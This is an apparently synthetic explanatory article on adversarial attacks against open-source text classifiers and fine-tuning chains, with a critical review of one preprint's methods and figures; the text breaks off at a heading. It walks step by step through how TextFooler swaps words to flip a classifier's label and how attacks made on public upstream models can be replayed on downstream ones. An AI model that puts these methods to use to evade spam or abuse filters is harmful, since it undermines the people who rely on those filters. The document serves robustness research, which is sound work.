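# Adversarial robustness of open-source text classifiers along fine-tuning chains

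## Text classifiers, fine-tuning chains and adversarial attacks

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Classifiers filter spam, sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag abusive posts, and mark sentences from company reports as good or bad news for investors. Few developers now train a classifier from scratch. Most download a published model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. They often publish the result, which another developer may download and fine-tune again. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts published models, and identified a model of origin for about 65 per cent of them.

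The adversarial robustness of a classifier is its ability to keep giving the right label when somebody deliberately alters the text to cause an error. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, traces the problem to spammers who began evading filters nearly twenty years earlier. It also states that sharing pre-trained models raises the risk by making classifiers less diverse. If a thousand classifiers descend from one model, a text that fools that model may fool many of them. But each fine-tuning changes the weights, which may remove a weakness or add a new one.

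### How an encoder becomes a classifier

A modern text classifier has two parts of very unequal size. The encoder turns a text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the classification head turns the vector into a label. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, is the usual example of an encoder. Its tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a stored vector for each token, the token's embedding. Twelve layers then mix these vectors, so that the vector for "flat" comes to depend on whether the neighbouring words concern beer or housing. At the end one vector of 768 numbers, h(x), stands for the whole text x. The head multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each label, adds a constant for each label, and converts the results into scores that sum to one:

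scores(x) = softmax(W h(x) + b)

The classifier outputs the label with the highest score. With two labels, W has 2 × 768 = 1,536 parameters. The base version of BERT has 110 million, so nearly all of the classifier's parameters are in the encoder.

Developers download a model as a checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Loading models* distinguishes a model's architecture, which is its structure, from a checkpoint, which is a set of weights for that architecture. Here, "checkpoint" also includes the tokenizer and configuration that come with the weights, since the weights can't be used without them.

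BERT's developers pre-trained it to guess missing words in a large body of text, and the head it used for that task cannot label reviews. Hugging Face's *Fine-tune a pretrained model* describes the usual remedy, which is to replace the pre-trained head with a new one whose weights start as random numbers. In the worked example, the new head has five outputs, one for each star rating of Yelp reviews. Training then runs labelled reviews through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights of both the head and the encoder to reduce the error. The adjustments are small (one version of the example starts from a learning rate of 0.00005 and makes three passes over the data), so the encoder keeps much of what it learned in pre-training, which is the main reason to expect it to keep some of its weaknesses too.

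A fine-tuning chain is a sequence of models f0, f1, f2 and so on, in which each model after f0 is fine-tuned from the one before it. For example, f0 could be a general encoder such as BERT. A developer fine-tunes it on film reviews and publishes f1, a sentiment classifier with the labels positive and negative. An analyst at a bank downloads f1 and fine-tunes it on sentences from financial news, labelled positive, negative or neutral, to produce f2. In the step from f1 to f2, f1 is the upstream model and f2 is the downstream model. Real chains are similar. The model finbert-fomc, which Qin and colleagues studied, descends from FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier with about 1.4 million downloads a month.

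The analyst's model, f2, starts with copies of f1's tokenizer, embeddings and all its encoder weights. Training then adjusts the embeddings and encoder weights but normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so a misspelt word breaks into the same pieces in both models.

f2 always inherits f1's encoder but only sometimes its classification head. In *Num_labels creates an error for some models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user wanted three labels (bad, medium, good) from a public sentiment model that had two. The model was a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and it failed to load because its head had 768 × 2 weights and three labels required 768 × 3. The user could fix this with an option that ignores the mismatch. In a second thread, *How do I change the classification head of a model?*, the same option is used to replace a head of 17 outputs with one of ten, whose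 weights the software initializes from scratch. When the number of labels stays the same, f2 starts with f1's trained head, as a reply in the forum's *Tutorial* thread points out for the same two-label sentiment model.

A bare encoder such as f0 doesn't assign labels, so it can't be made to give a wrong one. Robustness in this sense therefore applies only from f1 onward, and Qin and colleagues compared only pairs in which both models are finished classifiers.

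### TextFooler on a film review

An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier's answer changes even though the text's meaning and correct label stay the same. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known method for making such examples. Researchers still use it. For example, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its own defence of BERT with eleven others under TextFooler.

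One example in the 2019 paper is a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The procedure below and its final text come from Jin and colleagues, but the scores are made up.

Suppose that the classifier gives the review a score of 0.96 for "negative". TextFooler deletes one word at a time and queries the classifier again. The importance of a word is the resulting drop in the score of the correct label:

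importance of w = F(X) − F(X without w)

Deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.71, so the importance of that word is 0.25. Deleting "totally" lowers it to 0.84 and deleting "situations" to 0.88, so their importances are 0.12 and 0.08. If deleting a word is enough to flip the label, its importance also includes the rise in the other label's score. The program sorts the words by importance and skips function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

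It then takes the top word, "contrived", and looks up its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7 become candidates (a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The program discards candidates of a different part of speech and puts each of the rest into the sentence. It compares each new sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, and discards candidates that change the sentence too much. In another of the paper's examples, a remark about animated faces that are "very expressive", the attack wrote "affective" with this filter and "diction" without it.

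If any surviving candidates flip the label, the program picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, then stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word. For example, replacing "contrived" with "engineered" might lower the score to 0.78, then "totally" with "fully" to 0.61, and "situations" with "circumstances" to 0.44. With two labels, the label flips when that score falls below 0.5. The review now describes characters "fully estranged from reality" in "impossibly engineered circumstances", and the classifier labels it positive.

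Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. On a set of short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, changing 16.7 per cent of the words and sending an average of 166 queries per review. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, it cut accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent while changing only 6.1 per cent of the words.

The search causes the damage. When the same researchers replaced the same proportion of words at random, BERT still labelled 68.3 per cent of the short reviews correctly. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, found something similar in a small test of a DistilBERT spam filter with 98.75 per cent accuracy. They gave a few spam messages a fixed series of edits, such as "netw0rk" for "network", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase, and the filter did not reclassify any of them as legitimate.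 They ran no search, and they rightly do not treat the result as evidence of robustness. A classifier that withstands typing errors may still fail when an attacker tries a hundred variants and keeps the most damaging one.

An adversarial example must by definition keep the meaning of the original text, but it is not certain that the altered texts do. Jin and colleagues had human judges label 100 of the altered film reviews together with the originals, and the labels agreed in 92 per cent of cases. They also list failures, such as replacing "show" with "testify" in a sentence about someone who shows ransom money to another man. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) quote a review about "american teen comedies" that TextFooler turned into one about "usa childish comedies". They also report an earlier experiment in which judges correctly identified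 film-review sentences as real or computer-altered 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A clumsy text can still defeat an automatic filter that no human supervises. But if the meaning has changed, the classifier's new answer may be correct, and success rates from automatic attacks probably include some such cases.

### Other edits, and what the attacker can see

TextFooler replaces words, while character-level attacks misspell them, as when "graced" becomes "gaced" in one of Tonni and colleagues' examples. Paraphrase attacks rewrite whole phrases or sentences, often changing the syntax as well as the wording.

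Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute which edit will raise its error most. *destroR* (2025) cites HotFlip (2017) as the standard white-box attack on text. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the model's outputs. TextFooler is a black-box attack by this definition, although it needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

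Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but papers define it differently. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) applies the term to an attack guided by the model's output probabilities, which would make TextFooler grey-box too. For fine-tuning chains, it is more useful to call an attacker grey-box if they have the weights of the public upstream model but not those of the downstream model. The bank in the example may keep f2 on its own servers, but anyone can download f1, attack it with white-box access, and try the resulting texts on f2.

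### Three measures and one identity

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) covers only the attacked texts that the classifier first labelled correctly, and is the share of these that the attack makes it mislabel. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

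Take 1,000 invented reviews, and a classifier that labels 900 of them correctly. An attacker runs TextFooler on those 900 and flips 540. Clean accuracy is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. The ASR is 540/900, or 60 per cent. The classifier still labels 360 reviews correctly, so accuracy under attack is 36 per cent. One identity ties the three together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

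Here 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. The identity holds because the texts still labelled correctly after the attack are those labelled correctly at first minus those the attack flipped. All three figures must come from the same texts, and the attacker must skip the 100 initial errors. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, skips such texts because the model already mislabels them. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run on 200 film reviews. The model mislabelled 43 before the attack, and the attack flipped 128 of the other 157, an ASR of 81.5 per cent. That left 29 of the 200 correct, or 14.5 per cent, which is 0.785 × 0.185.

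The identity also gives an ASR for papers that report only accuracies. BERT's fall in accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent under TextFooler implies an ASR of 1 − 11.5/86.0, or about 87 per cent. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that a new attack, GAversary, cut a small convolutional classifier's accuracy from 76.83 to 5.82 per cent, an ASR of about 92 per cent. An older attack, BAE, cut it to 27.58 per cent, an ASR of about 64 per cent. GAversary also changed more of the text, altering 21 per cent of the words against BAE's 13 per cent. An ASR therefore depends on the attack and the limits placed on it as well as on the model.

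Papers also use different denominators. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) counts the flipped texts, as TextAttack does, but divides by the whole test set. Qin and colleagues define ASR as the proportion of all adversarial texts that the model labels wrongly, which can include errors the attack didn't cause. *S-GBT* (2026) measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the model first labelled correctly, so it equals 1 − ASR. For the 1,000 invented reviews, these definitions give quite different figures for the same attack.

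| Count | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR over texts first labelled correctly | 540 / 900 | 60% | TextAttack |
| ASR as flipped texts over all texts | 540 / 1,000 | 54% | *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* |
| ASR as all wrong answers over all texts, if the initial errors stay wrong | (540 + 100) / 1,000 | 64% | Qin and colleagues |
| Accuracy under attack over all texts | 360 / 1,000 | 36% | TextAttack |
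| Accuracy under attack over texts first labelled correctly | 360 / 900 | 40% | *S-GBT* |

The choice of measure matters little for a single model, but it can decide the result of a comparison between f1 and f2. Suppose that f1 labels 95 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, that f2, after fine-tuning on financial news, labels only 70 per cent correctly, and that an attack fools each model on exactly half of the reviews it first gets right. The ASR over those reviews is 50 per cent for both models. Counting every wrong answer as a share of all reviews gives 52.5 per cent for f1 and 65 per cent for f2, so fine-tuning seems to have reduced robustness. Counting only flipped reviews as a share of all reviews gives 47.5 and 35 per cent, so fine-tuning seems to have improved it. Both differences arise only because f2 is less accurate on film reviews before any attack.

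Counting only the texts that each model labelled correctly before the attack still leaves a small bias, because the 70 per cent of reviews that f2 still labels correctly are probably the easier ones. A stricter comparison would attack only the texts that both models label correctly.

### What can pass down a chain

Whether weaknesses pass from f1 to f2 involves several questions. One is whether the same texts fool both models. The replay transfer rate measures this as the share of altered reviews that fooled f1 and also fool f2 when sent to it unchanged. Another is whether f2 is more or less robust overall, which is tested by running a new attack that searches against f2 itself and comparing its ASR with the ASR for f1. Qin and colleagues rightly ask these two questions separately, because they can have different answers.

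The original TextFooler paper shows that a classifier can withstand adversarial texts made for another model and still be vulnerable to a direct attack, though the models it compares have no common ancestor. Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a small recurrent network. BERT labelled 87.9 per cent of them correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent of unaltered reviews. When they attacked BERT directly, its accuracy fell to 13.6 per cent. The reverse could happen in a fine-tuning chain, where f2 might misclassify most of the adversarial texts made for f1 and yet resist a new attack somewhat better than f1 does.

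Robustness that developers train in deliberately may not survive later fine-tuning. In adversarial training, developers add attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. When Jin and colleagues trained BERT this way on film reviews, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose modestly, from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. Suppose the publisher of f1 has done the same, and an analyst then builds f2 by fine-tuning f1 on ordinary sentences. Nothing in the analyst's training is designed to preserve that robustness. It may last because the weights change so little, or it may wear off within the first few thousand examples. It is similarly uncertain whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and triggers with a chosen word, though in that case the downstream user would want it removed.

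## Attacks on ten published upstream–downstream pairs

Qin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how fine-tuning affects the weaknesses of published classifiers, having attacked both models in each of ten upstream–downstream pairs from Hugging Face. They released the study as a preprint in August 2024 and believe it is the first on the robustness of fine-tuning chains there. It does not appear to have been published in a journal or replicated. They conclude that fine-tuning usually makes a classifier easier to attack, and that texts that fool an upstream model also tend to fool its downstream model. The experiments support these claims less firmly than the headline figures suggest, though both may well be true.

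### Choosing the pairs

The researchers started with about 29,000 fine-tuning chains and kept those whose publishers had declared every training dataset and whose models had each been downloaded at least 30 times in the previous month. This left ten upstream–downstream pairs. Three of them share an upstream model, FinBERT, so the ten pairs contain 18 models.

The researchers also added the most downloaded and the most reused text classifiers on the site, bringing the total from 18 to 20. The most reused is a DistilBERT model for English sentiment. It is less clear which model is the most downloaded. The researchers name a financial-news classifier, but it is already among the 18, and a Twitter sentiment model has the highest download count in the paper. Either way, the two additions affect only the averages for single models, not the comparison of upstream with downstream models.

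The table describes each model's task as its name or its page on Hugging Face indicates, with its downloads for one month in brackets.

| Pair | Upstream model | Downstream model | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Hate speech in tweets (275) | Harassment in Spanish tweets (219) | Up by more than 30 points |
| C2 | Sentiment of reviews (1,819) | Sentiment of reviews (122) | Up |
| C3 | FinBERT, financial sentiment (1,368,118) | FinBERT-FOMC, sentiment of US central bank minutes (203) | Up |
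| C4 | FinBERT | CryptoBERT (798) | Up |
| C5 | FinBERT | FinBERT-ESG, topics in company reports (2,583) | Up by more than 35 points |
| C6 | Chinese sentiment (1,819) | Chinese sentiment (64) | Up |
| C7 | Sentiment of financial news (5,732,795) | fs-distilroberta-fine-tuned (68) | Up |
| C8 | Japanese sentiment (1,762) | Japanese sentiment (186) | Up |
| C9 | Suicidal posts, ELECTRA (1,338) | Suicidal posts, ELECTRA (613) | Down |
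| C10 | Malay and English text, ELECTRA (114) | Malay and English text, ELECTRA (115) | Down |

The paper classes the first eight pairs as BERT models, a label it also uses for close relatives such as RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa. C9 and C10 use ELECTRA, an encoder with the same general structure but a different pre-training task.

### Six attacks on four sets of reviews

The texts to be altered came from four collections of English reviews. SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB contain film reviews, and Amazon polarity contains product reviews. Every review has the label positive or negative. Qin and colleagues sampled 100 from the training set of each collection and ran six attacks on them:

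- TextFooler replaces important words with near-synonyms, by the search described earlier.
- PWWS also substitutes synonyms, choosing words by how much the model's output changes when it alters or removes them.
- TextBugger finds the words that matter most and then misspells them or swaps them for others.
- HotFlip uses the model's gradients, which show how its error would respond to each possible edit, to choose the most damaging one.
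- SCPN rewrites a sentence with a trained paraphrase model, changing its syntax.
- The GAN attack uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce realistic text and the other to detect it. The attacker looks for generated texts that lie close to the original and that the classifier gets wrong.

For each model, the researchers ran six attacks on four collections, which gave 24 combinations and 2,400 attacked texts. TextBugger and the GAN attack involve chance, so they ran each of these three times and averaged the results. They produced the altered texts with OpenAttack, an open-source library, and submitted them to the models through Hugging Face's hosted interface. They do not explain how they obtained the gradients for HotFlip. A hosted interface normally returns labels and scores but no gradients, so they presumably ran that attack on downloaded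 weights.

For each pair they subtracted the upstream model's average ASR from the downstream model's:

δ = ASR(downstream) − ASR(upstream)

A positive δ means the attacks succeeded more often on the downstream model. These differences are in percentage points, although they appear in the paper with a per cent sign.

### The rise after fine-tuning

The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 52.70 per cent across the 20 models, with averages for individual models ranging from 30 to 78 per cent. TextFooler and PWWS succeeded most often, and TextBugger and the GAN attack least often. The choice of review dataset made little difference.

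ASR rose in all eight BERT-type pairs, by an average of 16.84 points, and fell in both ELECTRA pairs. The paper's abstract gives an average rise of 12.60 points. If that is the average over all ten pairs, the average change for the two ELECTRA pairs follows:

(10 × 12.60 − 8 × 16.84) / 2 = (126.00 − 134.72) / 2 = −4.36

So the ELECTRA models became slightly harder to attack, by about 4.4 points. The introduction gives 12.60 as the figure for BERT models alone, which contradicts the 16.84 in the results section. The numbers are consistent if 12.60 covers all ten pairs.

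Two pairs account for nearly half of the total rise among the BERT-type models. The figure for the Spanish harassment model (C1) is more than 30 points higher than for its upstream model, and the figure for FinBERT-ESG (C5) is more than 35 points higher. The other six therefore rose by less than 11.6 points on average. A rise of that size is still too large for the small samples to explain. One combination of attack and collection has a margin of error of about ten points because it contains only 100 texts, but a model's average over all 24 combinations has a margin of between two and five points. If each pair were as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of all eight rising would be 1 in 256. The rise therefore has some other cause, but it is hard to tell whether that cause is a loss of robustness.

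### Errors that no attack caused

The ASR that Qin and colleagues use can include errors that a model made before any attack, and they do not report clean accuracy. If those errors stay wrong under attack, ASR equals one minus accuracy under attack, so it rises when a model gets worse at labelling reviews, even if the model is no easier to attack. Lower clean accuracy alone could therefore account for the whole result. Suppose that the attacks flip 40 per cent of the reviews that each model in a pair first labels correctly. If clean accuracy falls from 90 per cent upstream to 62 per cent downstream, δ is 0.28 × 0.60, or 16.8 points, which is the average rise for the BERT-type pairs.

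The study's ASR includes texts that the model had already misclassified before the attack. This matters little when clean accuracy is high, as it is in many studies, but it matters a great deal here because most of the 18 paired models were never meant to classify English reviews. In an extreme case, a Japanese sentiment model that cannot interpret English might label every review "positive". If half of 100 reviews were negative, it would get 50 wrong both before and after the attack. By the study's method, its ASR would be 50 per cent, even though the attack changed none of its answers. The ASR would be zero if it were calculated only over texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

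The study's average of 52.70 per cent is thus close to what classifiers with no ability to judge reviews would score without any attack. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed on open-source classifiers performing their intended tasks. This doesn't mean published classifiers are safe, since TextFooler succeeded against BERT in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

The ranking of the attacks is more reliable. All six ran on the same reviews and models, so the models' initial errors were the same for each. When TextFooler and PWWS score higher than TextBugger, the difference must come from the attacks. It could still be because they allow larger changes to the text, which usually flip more labels.

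The 100 texts from each collection came from that collection's training set. The DistilBERT model, one of the two additions, was fine-tuned on SST-2, according to its full name, so its training data probably included some of its test sentences. A model tends to label such sentences correctly and with high scores, which may make them harder to attack than new ones.

### English reviews on Spanish, Chinese and Japanese models

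Testing every model on the same texts is reasonable, but it is only useful if all the models can do the task. If each classifier were tested on examples from its own field, a difference in ASR might arise because tweets are easier to attack than company reports. The researchers also point out that their four collections are standard and vary in length and style.

Five of the paired models (the harassment model in C1 and both models in C6 and C8) are for Spanish, Chinese or Japanese text. Their tokenizers hold few English words, so they may split an English review into rare fragments. A Japanese developer can learn very little from an attack on those fragments about how the model would handle a misspelt Japanese review.

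Some downstream models use labels that don't match those of the film reviews. The downstream model in C5 is *FinBERT-ESG*, whose Hugging Face page lists four labels: Environmental, Social, Governance and None. Its developers trained it on 2,000 sentences from company reports to help investors judge a firm's long-term sustainability. The only sensible label it can give a hostile film review is None, but the review's official label is "negative".

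Qin and colleagues don't say how they decided which answers were wrong in such cases. They cannot have compared the labels by name, because every answer from FinBERT-ESG would then have been an error and its ASR would have been 100 per cent, but no model averaged above 78 per cent. They may have matched the labels by number, so that label 1 of a model stood for label 1 of the reviews, and the "correct" answer for a film review could have been Social. Or they may have counted any change in the model's answer as a successful attack, contrary to their written definition. That rule would at least measure how easily edits disturb the model, but a classifier with four labels has more ways to change its answer than one with two, and changing a film review's label from Social to None does no harm.

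The same doubt applies to C1. Neither a hate-speech detector nor a harassment detector classifies reviews by sentiment, so a rise of more than 30 points between them depends heavily on how the researchers mapped the labels to sentiment. The problem is milder in the FinBERT pairs. FinBERT can predict "neutral", which is never correct for these reviews, and a descendant that predicts "neutral" more often will look less robust for that reason alone.

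C2 is the fairest of the ten comparisons because both of its models, judging by their names, classify reviews by sentiment, which is the task in the test. ASR rose in C2 too, which is some evidence for the paper's conclusion. But C2 is only one pair, and a fall in clean accuracy could have produced part of the rise.

### A pair that is probably not a pair

The largest rise, in C5, may be unrelated to fine-tuning. At least two models are named "FinBERT". Prosus publishes the one treated as upstream in the study. Its developers trained BERT further on financial text, then fine-tuned it on Financial PhraseBank, a set of labelled news sentences, to classify text as positive, negative or neutral.

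Other researchers made the second FinBERT. According to Hugging Face's *finbert pretrain*, they pre-trained it on 4.9 billion tokens of company reports, earnings calls and analysts' reports, then fine-tuned it for several tasks, including ESG classification. The requested citation on the FinBERT-ESG page is a paper by the same group. FinBERT-ESG therefore appears to descend from this second model, and at best shares an ancestor with its supposed upstream model.

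Such a mistake is easy to make because the page for FinBERT-ESG describes it only as "a FinBERT model", and the study used ChatGPT to extract upstream names from such descriptions. A manual check on 100 models found the method 97 per cent accurate. A 3 per cent error rate has little effect on a survey of thousands of models, but one error among ten pairs can change the average considerably. Without C5, the average rise is at most about 10.1 points over the other nine pairs and at most about 14.2 points over the seven remaining BERT-type pairs.

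The origin of the downstream model in C3 is also uncertain. Chen, Gössi and colleagues (2023), in *FinBERT-FOMC*, say they started from a single FinBERT but attribute to it the training data of both FinBERT models. When they report running this FinBERT on their sentences, they cite the paper behind the Prosus model, so the study may have this pair right. The model's Hugging Face page, *FinBERT-FOMC*, again names only "a FinBERT model".

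If C5 in fact compares two separately trained models, then two BERT-type classifiers can differ by more than 35 points on this measure without either being fine-tuned from the other. In that case, a difference of 10 or 15 points within a genuine pair is weak evidence about fine-tuning unless other differences between the two models can be ruled out as the cause.

In C3, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned FinBERT on 3,535 complicated sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve. They first cut each sentence down to the clause that seemed to carry its main sentiment and used FinBERT to supply the label. Accuracy on 1,375 hand-labelled sentences from the minutes rose from 84.1 to 88.3 per cent. The attacks on film reviews don't show what a user of the resulting model wants to know, which is whether an altered sentence about consumer spending would fool it more easily than it would fool FinBERT.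 The model could have become more fragile on reviews, which it no longer needs to classify, while becoming more robust on the minutes.

### Why ELECTRA might differ

The two ELECTRA pairs are the exceptions to the general rise, which Qin and colleagues suggest may be due to how ELECTRA is pre-trained. A small network called the generator replaces some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, decides whether each token is original or a replacement. Developers keep the discriminator and fine-tune it as a classifier. Attacks such as TextFooler also replace words with plausible alternatives, so Qin and colleagues suggest that a model with practice in spotting replacements may be better at resisting these attacks.

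This is a sensible hypothesis about why ELECTRA classifiers might be more robust than BERT classifiers, but it doesn't explain why ASR in the study fell further after another round of fine-tuning. The upstream and downstream models in each ELECTRA pair share the same pre-training, so whatever resistance it gave them was already present upstream. Ordinary labelled texts contain no replaced tokens, so it is hard to see why training on them would strengthen, rather than weaken, a model's ability to notice replacements.

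If exactly two of the ten pairs showed a fall, and chance alone decided which, they would be the two ELECTRA pairs only once in 45 times. But the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and they could have noticed others. They might have sorted the pairs by language, by whether the labels stayed the same, or by whether one developer made both models, and some such division will often line up with two exceptions out of ten. The fall is also small, averaging 4.4 points over the two pairs, which is about as large as the sampling error might be if the six attacks on each text tend to succeed or fail together.

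Two ELECTRA pairs are too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of other differences. One covers suicidal posts and the other Malay and English text, and no BERT-type pair in the study covers either subject. A better test would fine-tune BERT and ELECTRA on the same upstream data, then on the same downstream data, and repeat this with several random seeds. It could also compare attacks, because if the replaced-token account is right, ELECTRA's advantage should be large against TextFooler and PWWS and smaller against SCPN, which rewrites whole sentences. Qin and colleagues report the change after fine-tuning only as an average over all six attacks.

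They nevertheless use the pattern to suggest that users in security-critical settings should apply a published BERT-type model directly, because fine-tuning would make it less robust, but should fine-tune an ELECTRA model. The evidence is too weak to support either suggestion. The first is also of limited use to most people who fine-tune, since they do it because no published model has the labels they need.

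### Two readings of the transferable rate

The study's second main claim is that downstream models inherit weaknesses from upstream ones. Qin and colleagues define a "transferable rate" as the share of samples that successfully attacked the upstream model that also succeeded against the downstream model. This rate averaged 78.57 per cent, 20.33 points above the 58.24 per cent success rate for ordinary texts on the downstream models. They conclude that an attacker who knows the upstream model's weak points can target the downstream models more effectively.

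The 58.24 per cent figure appears to be the simple average attack success rate of the ten downstream models. Subtracting the 12.60-point rise gives 45.64 per cent for the upstream models. The average of the two is 51.9 per cent, close to the 52.70 per cent that the paper reports for all 20 models.

The meaning of the 78.57 per cent figure is harder to determine, because "sample" could mean two things. It may mean the altered text. In that case, the attacker changes a review until it fools f1, then sends the same altered review to f2 and fools it 78.57 per cent of the time. Such a replay transfer rate would be alarming, because a grey-box attacker would need no trial queries to f2, and its owner would see no suspicious series of near-identical texts.

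The sample may instead be the original review. The attacker finds out which reviews can be altered to fool f1, then attacks f2 starting from the original text of those reviews, perhaps ending with quite different edits. In that case the 78.57 per cent measures whether the same reviews are easy to attack on both models. The attacker still has to query f2 or have its weights, and learns from f1 only which reviews to attack.

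The paper's wording is consistent with both fresh attacks and replay. Its definition refers to an "original sample" that successfully attacks the upstream model, and elsewhere the paper uses that term for the unaltered text, which suggests fresh attacks. The comparison with a "standard dataset" also makes most sense if both figures come from fresh attacks, one on selected reviews and one on all of them. But in the introduction, successful samples "remain effective" against the downstream model, which sounds like replay. The introduction also gives a different figure, 71.3 per cent, without explanation.

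The results for individual attacks are consistent with either figure. The rate exceeded 60 per cent for HotFlip, TextFooler, PWWS and SCPN, and so presumably did not for TextBugger and the GAN attack. If the six attacks count equally, the first four must average at least 88 per cent to produce an overall average of 78.57 per cent, and at least 77 per cent to produce one of 71.3. However, "over 60 per cent" would understate rates near 90.

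### What two unrelated models would share

On the fresh-attack reading, even a large gap between 78.57 and 58.24 per cent need not come from inheritance. Some reviews are easy to attack on almost any classifier. A lukewarm review with one decisive adjective is a better target than a page of praise. Suppose that half of all reviews are easy and half are hard, and that an attack succeeds on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 25 per cent of the hard ones, whatever the model. Its overall success rate is 60 per cent. Now take two classifiers with no common ancestor and look only at the reviews on which the first one failed. Most of these are easy, so the attack on the second succeeds more often than usual:

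(0.95² + 0.25²) / (0.95 + 0.25) = 0.965 / 1.20 ≈ 80 per cent

This 20-point gain is the same as in the study, even though neither model inherited anything from the other. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the comparison with ordinary texts can't isolate the effect of a shared origin.

Errors that the models make before any attack inflate the rate further on either reading. If both the upstream and the downstream model answered "positive" to every review, the study would count every negative review as "fooling" both. The transferable rate would be 100 per cent and the success rate on ordinary reviews would be 50 per cent, even though no attack had any effect. Several of the tested models could behave similarly on English text.

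The study lacks the control needed to measure inheritance, which is a classifier for the same task with a different ancestor, tested on the same samples. If the samples that defeated the upstream model defeated 79 per cent of its descendants and 60 per cent of unrelated models, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much descent adds. C5 happens to be close to such a control, but the researchers counted it among the related pairs, where it can only make the comparison less clear.

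A text that has fooled the upstream model is a better candidate for testing the downstream model than a text picked at random, whether because the models share ancestry or because the text is easy to attack. In either case, the paper suggests that developers use such texts to train detectors of adversarial text or to harden the downstream model.

### Single steps between models that others made

The study tested only single fine-tuning steps, from one finished classifier to the next, although its title refers to chains. Its results therefore can't show whether changes in robustness add up over several rounds of fine-tuning. A second round might raise ASR by another dozen points or not at all. Weaknesses that survive the first step four times in five might survive the second at the same rate, or at nearly 100 per cent if the first step had already removed the fragile ones.

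The researchers also did not fine-tune any of the models themselves. They compared published models, whose developers had used different data, numbers of passes and learning rates. This makes the sample realistic, which is the study's main strength, but it means each downstream model can be compared only with its own upstream model. For someone building a classifier for Federal Reserve minutes, it would be more useful to compare a model fine-tuned for that task from FinBERT with one fine-tuned for it directly from BERT. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a classifier of biased text, training some models directly on the target data and others on a larger dataset first.

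## What an extra round of fine-tuning does to robustness

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned every model themselves, by both the direct and the longer route, so they could hold constant much of what varied among Qin and colleagues' published pairs. In the main experiment, neither route included training meant to improve robustness.

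The tasks were to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Each had its own dataset, split equally between texts labelled biased and non-biased. On the direct route, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 600 texts from the target dataset. On the longer route, they first fine-tuned it on 12,000 texts from one of the other two datasets, in a single pass, and then on 600 texts from the target. The second stage lasted up to six passes, and they kept the version with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. They did this with ten models, from BERT to Gemma 2B (2 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion).

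They attacked every finished classifier with TextFooler and with A2T, a white-box attack that also substitutes synonyms but uses the model's gradients to find the important words. Unlike Qin and colleagues, they calculated ASR only over texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

### GPT-2 on gender bias

GPT-2 is a generative language model that the researchers adapted to classify. When they fine-tuned it directly on gender bias, its clean accuracy was 0.763 and its ASR was 0.397. With an earlier round on one of the other tasks, accuracy rose to 0.791 and ASR to 0.478. These figures average the two attacks and, on the longer route, the two possible first tasks. Accuracy under attack follows from the identity given earlier:

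direct: 0.763 × (1 − 0.397) = 0.460

with an extra round: 0.791 × (1 − 0.478) = 0.413

Out of 1,000 texts, the extra round gains 28 correct labels when nobody attacks and loses 47 when somebody does.

Turbal and colleagues describe this as a 20.4 per cent increase in ASR, which is a relative change (0.081 / 0.397). The absolute rise is 8.1 percentage points. Their discussion attributes the increase to the hate-speech dataset, but their table lists it under gender bias. For hate speech, GPT-2's ASR rose by only 0.9 points. Their "up to 80%" increase for GPT-2 is also relative, with ASR rising from 16.4 to 29.8 per cent under A2T.

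### Results for ten models

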